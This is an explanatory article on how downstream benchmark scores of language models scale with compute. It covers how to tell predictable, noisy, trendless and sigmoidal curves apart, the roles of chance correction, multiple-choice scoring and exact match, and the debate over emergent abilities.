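# Telling noisy, flat and sigmoidal scaling apart in language model benchmarks

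## What a downstream scaling curve shows

A downstream scaling curve plots the scores of a series of language models on a task against the computation used to train each one. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and downstream tasks are the things people use that ability for, such as answering exam questions or writing code. Developers draw these curves because small models are much cheaper to train than large ones. If the small models' scores follow a regular curve, developers can extend it to estimate a larger model's score before paying to train it. This works well on some tasks, but on others the scores scatter widely, show no trend, or stay flat and then climb steeply, and the estimate can be far off.

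### Compute and loss

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. Developers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and run the model over it. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then nudges the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The number of parameters, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$, together determine the pretraining compute $C$, the count of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the run:

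$$C \approx 6ND$$

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, got the six by counting operations. Running the model forward on one token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes $2N$ operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about $6N$. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, but they make little difference. When Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared it with a fuller count for six models, the ratio of the two ran from 0.99 to 1.10.

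To see how much a model has learned, developers test it on text kept out of training. At each position in the text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average of these values is the validation loss, and lower is better. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right token.

Loss falls with scale in a remarkably regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found power laws in parameters, data and compute, some of them holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The form in general use today comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to over 400 models:

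$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $E$ is the part that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. All five constants come from fitting, and they hold for one kind of training text and one tokenizer.

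The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the error to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their own fit, to 240 data points recovered from a published chart, gives $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $a = 0.3478$ and $b = 0.3658$. The table below applies that formula to three models, each with 20 training tokens per parameter. The last row is well beyond the range of the models used in the fit.

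| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Loss minus $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 2.53 | 0.71 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.96 | 0.14 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the last column by about 0.44.

### How a task gets its score

People use language models to do tasks, so developers test them on tasks as well as measuring their validation loss. The most common tests are multiple choice. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such testing, gives the example of a school science question about whether the Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The scorer appends each answer in turn, adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's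 tokens, and counts the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so scorers often divide the total by the answer's length. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the four answers, and the scorer compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. In both formats, accuracy is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring answer is correct.

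Details such as the question format affect scores a lot. In published results that Gu and colleagues collected for ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Llama3-8B scores 60.2% in the cloze format and 78.6% in the lettered format, both with 25 solved examples in the prompt. All points on a curve therefore have to come from the same format.

For other tests the model writes its answer out. Exact match counts the answer as right only if it agrees with a reference answer, which suits arithmetic problems and trivia. It suits code badly, because many different programs do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead ran each program against tests of its behaviour. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average. The score is a pass rate, written pass@k: the probability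 that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem passes all its tests, averaged over problems. To estimate it they drew $n = 200$ attempts per problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the ratio is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all failures. A problem with 10 successes in 200 attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of about 41%.

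### Chance level

A model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. The chance level is the score that guessing would earn: 50% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, 25% on the four-option exam MMLU, 20% on CommonsenseQA with its five options. For exact match and pass rates it is practically zero. To put tasks on a common footing, evaluators rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. If $Q$ is the raw accuracy, the chance-corrected accuracy is

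$$Q' = \frac{Q - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

After correcting for chance, a raw score of 40% on a four-option test becomes $(0.40 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20$. The same 40% on a two-option test becomes −0.20, which is worse than guessing.

Skipping the correction for chance can reverse a comparison between models. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a post about a public ranking of models, gives an example with one written-answer test and one two-option test. Model A scores 0 on the first and 52 on the second, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25, even though both models score about what guessing would get on the two-option test and only B solves any of the written problems. After the correction, with below-chance scores set to zero, B has the higher average, 5 to 2.

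*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) sets negative values to zero in its version of the formula. This is harmless when averaging tasks but misleading when checking whether a curve is flat, because it removes the lower half of the scatter around chance and leaves a spurious positive score. The chance level can also be slightly off, since a weak model that favors short answers, for example, may not score exactly 25%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the chance level by averaging the scores of 10 tiny models.

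The correction for chance only shifts and stretches the vertical axis, so it cannot turn a flat curve into a rising one. It also stretches the scatter, by a factor of two on a two-option test.

### Model ladders and logarithmic axes

The cleanest data for a scaling curve come from a model ladder, a set of models trained by one recipe at increasing compute. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, built one with four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The 16 models shared their architecture and data mix with two much larger target models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose scores the ladder was meant to forecast. The 16 runs together took $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute for the two targets. The forecasts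 therefore have to extrapolate far, since by the $6ND$ rule the targets took roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder.

The shared training recipe also has to work well at every model size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, trying different numbers of training configurations (learning rates and similar settings) at each size and keeping the best. With 4 configurations per size, no scaling law was visible even in the loss. One appeared with 64, but it predicted larger models accurately only with 256. Some of the irregularity in a ladder can therefore come from poorly tuned small models.

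Each model is a point on the scaling plot, with its score on the vertical axis and its compute on the horizontal axis. The compute axis is almost always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. On a linear axis extending to Bhagia and colleagues' larger target model, their whole ladder of smaller models would sit in the leftmost half a percent.

Whether the vertical axis is logarithmic too makes a great difference to what a reader sees. Take a power law, $y = kC^{-\alpha}$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

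$$\log y = \log k - \alpha \log C$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The last column of the table above behaves this way, with a slope of about −0.18. The loss itself does not. It bends as it nears the floor $E$, so anyone who wants the straight line has to estimate $E$ and subtract it first.

Accuracy cannot follow a straight line for long, because it has a floor at chance and a ceiling at 100%. A simple curve with both limits is the logistic curve. With $x = \log_{10} C$, midpoint $x_0$ and steepness $s$, it is

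$$Q' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x - x_0)}}$$

Choosing $s = 2$ for illustration gives these values:

| Compute relative to midpoint | Chance-corrected accuracy | Raw accuracy, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 26% |
| 1/10 | 0.12 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 99% |

The first tenfold increase in compute adds 8 raw points and the next adds 29. After the midpoint the gains shrink again, so the curve is S-shaped when plotted against log compute. The score is rising even at the start, where the curve looks flat. Far below the midpoint the formula reduces to roughly $e^{s(x-x_0)}$, which is a power of $C$, so the lower arm of the S becomes a straight rising line if the vertical axis is also logarithmic.

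Real scores do take this form. Chen and colleagues found that HumanEval pass rates followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, against the logarithm of model size, while their code models' loss on held-out code followed a power law. On the multiple-choice benchmarks ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, Krajewski and colleagues measured accuracies that curve upwards at low compute and level off at high compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also uses a saturating sigmoid of log compute to describe the performance attainable at a given budget.

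### The forecaster's decision

Someone who has scores from small models and wants to predict a large model's score can extrapolate, collect more data (more model sizes, repeated runs or more test questions), or decline to forecast. The choice matters because people act on forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that knowing a model's capabilities in advance can help with decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems, leaving out the 15 hardest. It registered the forecasts before training ended, and most were close. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so an extrapolation would have got even the direction wrong.

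A forecaster first has to work out what kind of curve the points belong to. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) argue in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that predictable scaling, meaning steady improvement with little scatter around a simple trend, has to be established for each task before anyone relies on it. Three of the other shapes they classify are easy to confuse when the models are few or small. In noisy scaling, the score improves, but individual models lie far from the trend. In trendless scaling, the score is flat, or so scattered that no trend is visible. In sigmoidal scaling, which they call breakthrough scaling, the score is flat, then climbs steeply, then levels off. If the largest model tested used a hundredth of the midpoint compute in the table above, the highest raw score would be 26%, and from those scores alone a forecaster could hardly distinguish a sigmoidal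 task from one on which larger models never improve.

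## The shapes found so far and how common each is

Lourie and colleagues sorted benchmark tasks into six scaling behaviours, including sigmoidal and trendless. They found that scaling was predictable on 18 of 46 common tasks, or 39%. That figure depends heavily on which models and tasks they included and how they defined the behaviours.

### Six behaviours

Their horizontal axis is validation loss, not compute, so the table describes what happens to the score as loss falls.

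| Behaviour | What the score does as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises, with little variation around the trend |
| Inverse | Falls |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling |
| Noisy | Rises, but with wide variation around the trend |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or varies too much for a trend to be visible |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off |

Lourie and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for how much variation makes a task noisy or how steep a rise must be to count as abrupt. They chose this deliberately, so that their conclusions would not depend on one formula for the scaling law. They concede that researchers might disagree about individual tasks, but point out that researchers might also disagree about formal criteria.

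BIG-bench, an earlier and large collaborative collection of tasks for language models, gave each task two numerical scores. The linearity score was high if performance improved steadily with model size. The breakthroughness score was high if most of the improvement came suddenly once models were large enough. Scores like these make the sorting repeatable, though someone still has to choose the formulas and decide what counts as a high score.

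The first version of Lourie and colleagues' paper described "breakthrough" tasks as those that a sigmoid fits better, while the published version defines them by an abrupt rise. But a sigmoid can rise gradually. The logistic curve tabulated in the previous section takes a ten-thousandfold increase in compute to climb from 2% to 98%, which few people would call abrupt. A task can therefore count as a breakthrough under one description but not the other.

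"Trendless" covers two quite different situations. On some tasks the score really is flat over the range tested. On others it may be rising, but the scatter hides the rise. More data will not move a task of the first kind, but it can turn one of the second kind into a noisy task. Suppose, for illustration, that a score rises by 3 points for each unit drop in loss, that individual models typically lie 3 points from the trend, and that the models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.5. With $n$ models, the typical error in the estimated slope is roughly

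$$\frac{3}{0.5\sqrt{n}}$$

With 9 models, the standard error of the slope is 2 points per unit of loss, so a true slope of 3 is hard to tell from zero. With 36 models, the standard error falls to 1 and the trend is fairly clear. Nine models spread over twice the range of losses would also give a standard error of 1. Whether a task counts as noisy or trendless therefore depends on the set of models as much as on the task.

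### A census of 46 tasks

The scores in the census come from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models on three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 5 to 640 training tokens per parameter. They tested the models on 46 tasks from LLM Foundry, MosaicML's evaluation package. The tasks range from reading comprehension and common sense to arithmetic and law school admission questions. The chance level is zero for 13 tasks, 25% for 20 and 50% for 13.

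Gadre and colleagues had already noticed that performance scaled differently across tasks. On ARC-Easy, the error rate decayed exponentially as loss fell. On a BIG-bench task about computer science algorithms, the scores looked like a step function. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, scores stayed near chance. In the six-way scheme, these three patterns would roughly correspond to predictable, breakthrough and trendless scaling.

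Lourie and colleagues judged 18 of the 46 tasks to be predictable and divided the other 28 among the five remaining classes. CommonsenseQA, for example, was nonmonotonic. The 46 tasks include BoolQ, HellaSwag and 15 tasks from BIG-bench, so a forecaster can easily encounter irregular scaling on a widely used benchmark.

They also fitted a curve to each task. They took the formula from Gadre and colleagues, who had proposed it for the average error over many tasks. Written for accuracy $Q$ and validation loss $L$, it is

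$$Q = 1 - \epsilon + k e^{-\gamma L}$$

The constant $1-\epsilon$ is the accuracy that very poor models approach, $k$ sets the size of the improvement, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly accuracy improves as loss falls. For models trained on C4, Gadre and colleagues found $\epsilon = 0.850$, $k = 2.08$ and $\gamma = 0.756$ for the average of 17 tasks. This gives an average accuracy of 25% at a loss of 4, 37% at a loss of 3 and 46% at a loss of 2.5. Accuracy forms a straight line when plotted against $e^{-\gamma L}$, so Lourie and colleagues call this linear scaling, even though the curve bends when plotted against loss.

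They fitted the constants for each task by minimizing the mean squared error with differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and recombines the better ones. They let $\epsilon$ range from 0 to 1, $\ln k$ from 0 to 20 and $\gamma$ from 0 to 20, and set SciPy's population multiplier to 60. For each fit they reported $R^2$, the share of the variance in the scores that the curve accounts for.

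Within these bounds, the fitted accuracy can never fall as loss improves, so the closest fit to a task with inverse scaling is a nearly flat line. The formula also has no plateau at the top, so it cannot fit the whole curve of a breakthrough task. It can fit the lower part of a sigmoid, which is close to exponential. A task whose scores have only begun to climb may therefore look predictable in a set of small models and turn out to be sigmoidal once larger models reach the plateau.

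A high $R^2$ is decent evidence of a trend, but a low one does not distinguish noisy from trendless scaling. If a task's scores vary only slightly around chance, a horizontal line fits them very well, but $R^2$ is close to zero because there is no trend to explain. A task whose scores rise with enough scatter also gets a low $R^2$.

### The same tasks in a second set of models

If the task alone determined which of the six behaviours appears, a task should keep its label when someone else trains the models. Lourie and colleagues checked this with DataDecide, a collection of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025. DataDecide and the census have ten tasks in common: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA (SIQA) and WinoGrande.

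To put both sets of models on one axis, they measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints (copies of models saved partway through training) on C4's validation text. The checkpoints covered five model sizes between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, five training corpora and eight points in training. Using one validation text mattered because changing it can reverse which training corpus looks better.

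Three tasks behaved differently in the two sets:

- CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the census but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide.
- BoolQ looked trendless in DataDecide, while a trend was easier to see in the census.
- MMLU rose in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter were very different.

BoolQ got the label "trendless" in DataDecide because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to appear. This is the slope problem from the worked example above. The census models covered a wider range, so the trend was visible.

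CommonsenseQA is harder to explain because the two groups used different model architectures and evaluation software. LLM Foundry also gives CommonsenseQA four answer options, which puts chance at 25%, whereas the original test has five. The prompts, number of solved examples and question format may also differ. The comparison shows that such details can change the shape of a curve, but it doesn't show which of them did so here.

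The LLM Foundry version of SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, had wrong answer labels. The maintainers fixed them in version 0.5.0, but Gadre and colleagues used version 0.4.0 for at least some of their experiments. Wrong labels can change the shape of a scaling curve. If the labels are random, the curve stays flat even as models improve. If the labels on a two-option test are reversed, better models score worse, which looks like inverse scaling. Anyone who finds an odd curve should therefore read a few of the questions and their answers before looking for a deeper cause.

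Lourie and colleagues excluded SIQA from their analyses for this reason, although their 18 and 28 tasks add up to the full 46. Removing one task would make little difference, changing the predictable share to 38% or 40%, depending on the class it came from.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more quantitative comparison of these ten tasks by testing several ways of predicting accuracy during training runs. The simplest was to guess a task's average accuracy in the data used for fitting, whatever the model. Another was a logistic curve from loss to accuracy, fitted separately to each task. A third, NeuNeu, was a small neural network that took in the accuracies from the first 20% of a run and the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens of validation text. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

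| Task | Average guess | Logistic curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| SIQA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

On eight of the tasks, the logistic curve's error is about a third to a half lower than the error from guessing the average score. On BoolQ and MMLU it is only 8% lower, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true loss at the point it had to predict.

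The last column helps to distinguish a badly chosen curve from real noise. On HellaSwag, NeuNeu's error is an eighth of the logistic curve's, so the scores follow a regular path that the logistic curve misses. Most of that gain comes from using the start of the run, since a version given only the earlier accuracies had an error of 0.9 points. On BoolQ, NeuNeu's error is still 5.3 points. A more flexible method does not help much there, which suggests that BoolQ scores are noisy, at least in these models.

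These errors are averages over several kinds of test, some of them hard. Hu and colleagues fitted their methods to DataDecide runs, then tested them on new DataDecide runs and on model families with other training data and architectures. The logistic curve's error was about four times as large on the other families, so part of the error in the middle column comes from moving between families. Across all 66 tasks, the average error was 3.56 points for the logistic curve and 1.99 for NeuNeu. Hu and colleagues conclude that no simple family of formulas covers every task. If they are right, some tasks that don't fit a given formula can still be forecast by other means.

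### What the 39% measures

The models in the census were small. According to the design Gadre and colleagues describe, 95 of the 104 had 411 million parameters or fewer. The three largest each had 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens, and took about $5.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, roughly half the compute of the middle row in the previous section's loss table. Many of the tasks were too hard for models of this size, and scores on MMLU were close to chance. A similar census of larger models could well produce a different split.

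For their main results, Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points or more above chance, to make sure they were "measuring signal, not noise". CommonsenseQA and the computer science task with the step-like scores both passed this filter, even though neither scales regularly.

Fifteen of the 46 tasks have fewer than 300 questions, and two have only 32. One more correct answer raises the score by about 3 percentage points on a 32-question test, but by only 0.01 on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. Short tests may therefore cause the scatter in some of the irregular curves. Some tasks also overlap, since HellaSwag, MMLU, a simple arithmetic test and the WinoGender test each appear in two versions. All 46 tasks count equally towards the 39%.

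Sorting the tasks also takes judgement, and moving three borderline ones into or out of the predictable group would change its share from 39% to 46% or 33%. The 46 tasks are not a random sample of benchmarks, and even if they were, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 54%. I would not use 39% as the probability that a new task will scale predictably. It is better supported that irregular curves are common among standard benchmarks at this scale, which would remain true even if a fair number of tasks were reclassified.

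Scaling can look much more regular with a different selection of tasks and a different formula. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. This is consistent with the census, because they held more of the training recipe constant and used popular benchmarks, while the census included 32-question tests.

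An average over many tasks is easier to forecast than a single task. Gadre and colleagues used six smaller models per training corpus to predict the error rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The table shows how far off the predictions were, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training corpus | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 80% | 17% | 0.14% |
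| RedPajama | 5% | 26% | 8% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 82% | 2% | 2.94% |

Averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel, and a sudden rise on one task moves the average only slightly. Even the average over all 46 tasks, most of them irregular, was forecast to within 3%. The forecasts for single tasks were inaccurate and also depended heavily on which models were used for fitting. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of the six models used for fitting, the error of the C4 forecast fell from 29% to 1% for ARC-Easy but rose from 17% to 96% for OpenBookQA. For RedPajama, the error in forecasting the average also rose, from 0.05% to 10.64%.

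## How the choice of score shapes the curve

Some of the irregularity in downstream curves comes from the scoring. On a multiple-choice question, a model assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities tend to change gradually as models grow. The scorer then reduces them to one point or none, so a steady gain in probability can produce a rough, flat or S-shaped curve.

### From log-probability to accuracy

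Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the regularity gets lost. They broke the scoring of a question into steps:

1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability.
2. Exponentiating it gives the answer's probability $p$ among all the texts the model could have written at that point.
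3. Dividing $p$ by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. The question counts as correct if that share is the largest.

The table follows one four-option question through these steps for three models. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Model | $p$, correct option | $\ln p$ | $p$, best wrong option | $p$, other two together | Share of correct option | Points |
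|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.004 | −5.5 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Large | 0.016 | −4.1 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 1 |

The log-probability rises by the same amount each time, while the points go from 0 to 0 to 1. The correct option's share also rises in this example, but it doesn't have to. If the medium model had assigned the best wrong option a probability of 0.010, the correct option's share would have dropped to 0.27, even though its own probability had quadrupled.

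To see how often this happens, Schaeffer and colleagues scored five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU. The models had between 70 million and 13 billion parameters, and most families included copies saved at several points in training. For each question, they calculated how strongly each score correlated with pretraining compute across the models in a family. A rank correlation of 1 means the score rose every time compute did.

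On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Exponentiating the log-probability made no difference, because it leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. When the score was the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options, only about 40% of the questions were above 0.75, and with accuracy even fewer were. The correlations weakened in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues checked, whichever of three correlation measures they used.

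Part of the last drop is a matter of arithmetic. A question that goes from wrong to right once, and stays right, takes only two values, so its rank correlation with compute cannot reach 1. If a fraction $q$ of a large set of models gets it right, the correlation is

$$\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

This correlation is at most 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the change falls in the middle half of the models. A perfectly orderly question that changes earlier or later therefore counts as weakly correlated. The drop from 90% to 40% is better evidence of lost regularity, because the share can take any value between 0 and 1.

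### The wrong options

The third step does damage because the score also depends on how the wrong options split the remaining probability. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question has 0.4 of the probability. The model gets the point if the other three options have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has the whole remaining 0.6. The split matters only when the correct answer has between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the model always gets the point, and below 0.25 it never does, because some other option must have more.

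Better models often give more probability to wrong answers as well as right ones. For example, the first section included a question about whether the Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. A model that has learned to expect a rock or a metal will give all four options more probability before it has learned which one is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as compute increased, but only loosely. At any given probability for the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

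Averaging over a long test does not necessarily remove this problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was close in probability to the correct answer, so there is no general reason to expect the gains and losses to cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. They leave open whether such forecasts would hold for larger models.

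### Flip points

This account of a single question also explains the shape of the whole curve. Let $x = \log_{10} C$ be the logarithm of compute, and define the margin of question $i$ as

$$m_i(x) = \ln p_i^{\text{correct}}(x) - \ln p_i^{\text{best wrong}}(x)$$

The model gets the question right when the margin is above zero. Suppose that each margin rises smoothly and crosses zero once, at a flip point $x_i$. Accuracy at $x$ is then the fraction of the $n$ questions whose flip points lie at or below $x$:

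$$Q(x) = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } x_i \le x}{n}$$

The accuracy curve is the cumulative distribution of the flip points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a benchmark score is the probability that a smoothly changing quantity exceeds a threshold. Here the quantity is the margin and the threshold is zero. On a four-option test, about a quarter of the margins are above zero from the start by luck, so the curve starts at chance and the distribution describes the rise from there.

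If a test has a few easy questions, many medium ones and a few hard ones, the flip points cluster around the middle and their cumulative distribution is S-shaped. A logistic distribution of flip points gives exactly the logistic curve of the first section. If the flip points have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, measured in powers of ten of compute, the steepness is $s = \pi/(\sigma\sqrt{3}) \approx 1.8/\sigma$. The curve tabulated in the first section, with $s = 2$, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9, or a factor of 8 in compute.

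The next table shows how much the spread matters. It assumes normally distributed flip points and gives the percentage of questions that have flipped.

| Compute relative to the median flip point | Wide spread ($\sigma = 1$) | Narrow spread ($\sigma = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 16% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 38% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62% | 89% |
| 10 | 84% | 100% |

With the narrow spread, a fourfold increase in compute takes the score from 11% to 89%, even though no question's margin changes suddenly. If all margins rise by $b$ for each tenfold increase in compute, and their starting values have a standard deviation of $\tau$, then the spread is $\sigma = \tau/b$. The curve is steep if the questions are similarly hard (small $\tau$) or if the margins grow quickly (large $b$). Questions can also flip together because they share a prerequisite. In the lettered format, for example, a model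 that cannot yet connect an option with its letter will miss questions it could otherwise answer.

Real margins can cross zero more than once. When a margin is close to zero, small differences between training runs can flip the answer between right and wrong. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) measured this with BERT, an older language model that needs a second round of training, called finetuning, for each task. Two copies that differed only in the random seed for finetuning disagreed on about 8% of the questions in MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Their overall accuracies differed by 0.1 percentage points because the flips almost entirely cancelled out.

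Whether flips cause visible scatter depends on how many there are and whether they go in the same direction. Suppose 30% of the questions on a test are toss-ups and they flip independently. The standard deviation of the score is then 0.9 points on a 1,000-question test and 2.7 points on a 100-question test. If the toss-ups share a cause, such as how a model interprets the prompt, they flip together and a longer test reduces the scatter much less.

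Some reversals persist. Zhong and colleagues trained 50 models of each size to separate reversals from chance. They found that the largest BERT model was worse than the smallest on at least 4% of the MNLI questions, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Some of these questions had wrong or disputed labels, but others did not. For newer models, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%) on which models with at most 10 billion parameters consistently beat models with at least 70 billion. Accuracy rises only if gains outnumber losses, so enough reversals at one scale can make a curve dip.

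A curve is flat when the wrong options gain as much log-probability as the right one, which leaves the margins unchanged. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern for LaMDA, a family of Google models, on three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. Up to about $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the loss on the correct answers improved, but the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together and accuracy stayed close to chance. At a larger scale, the log-probabilities separated and accuracy rose substantially. One of the three tasks has only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

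The loss on the correct answers can fall even if the model gets no better at picking them. Wei and colleagues point out that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. On a two-option test, a model that puts 99% on an option picked at random has an average loss on the correct answers of $-(\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01)/2 = 2.31$. A model that puts 50% on each option is also guessing, but its loss is 0.69, less than a third as large.

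### Exact match

Exact match produces a steep curve by another route. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the answer has $L$ tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is

$$Q = p^L$$

For an answer of 10 tokens, this gives:

| Success per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
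| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose each answer is ten tokens long, token errors are independent, and an answer counts only if every token is correct. Raising per-token success from 0.50 to 0.80 then removes three wrong tokens per answer on average and adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two and adds almost 80. A model at 0.50 would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and so appear completely unable to do the task.

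Tokens in real answers vary in difficulty. If nine of the ten tokens each have a success probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.30, the chance of a fully correct answer is 27%. Using the average probability of 0.92 in the formula would give 44%. On tasks like this, the curve mostly follows the success probability of the hardest token.

The formula also shows what longer answers do. If the loss per token falls as a power law, $\ell = kC^{-a}$, then $p = e^{-\ell}$ and

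$$Q = e^{-LkC^{-a}}$$

A longer answer has the same effect as a larger $k$. It moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic compute axis without making it steeper. Small models then score near zero over a wider range, so the later climb looks more surprising.

### The argument that emergence is a mirage

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed it. They already suspected that exact-match scoring might hide gradual progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) generalized this suspicion in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* and supported their argument with several tests. They proposed that the jumps in performance come mostly from scores that distort a smoothly falling error rate per token, and that small test sets exaggerate the jumps by rounding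 low scores down to zero.

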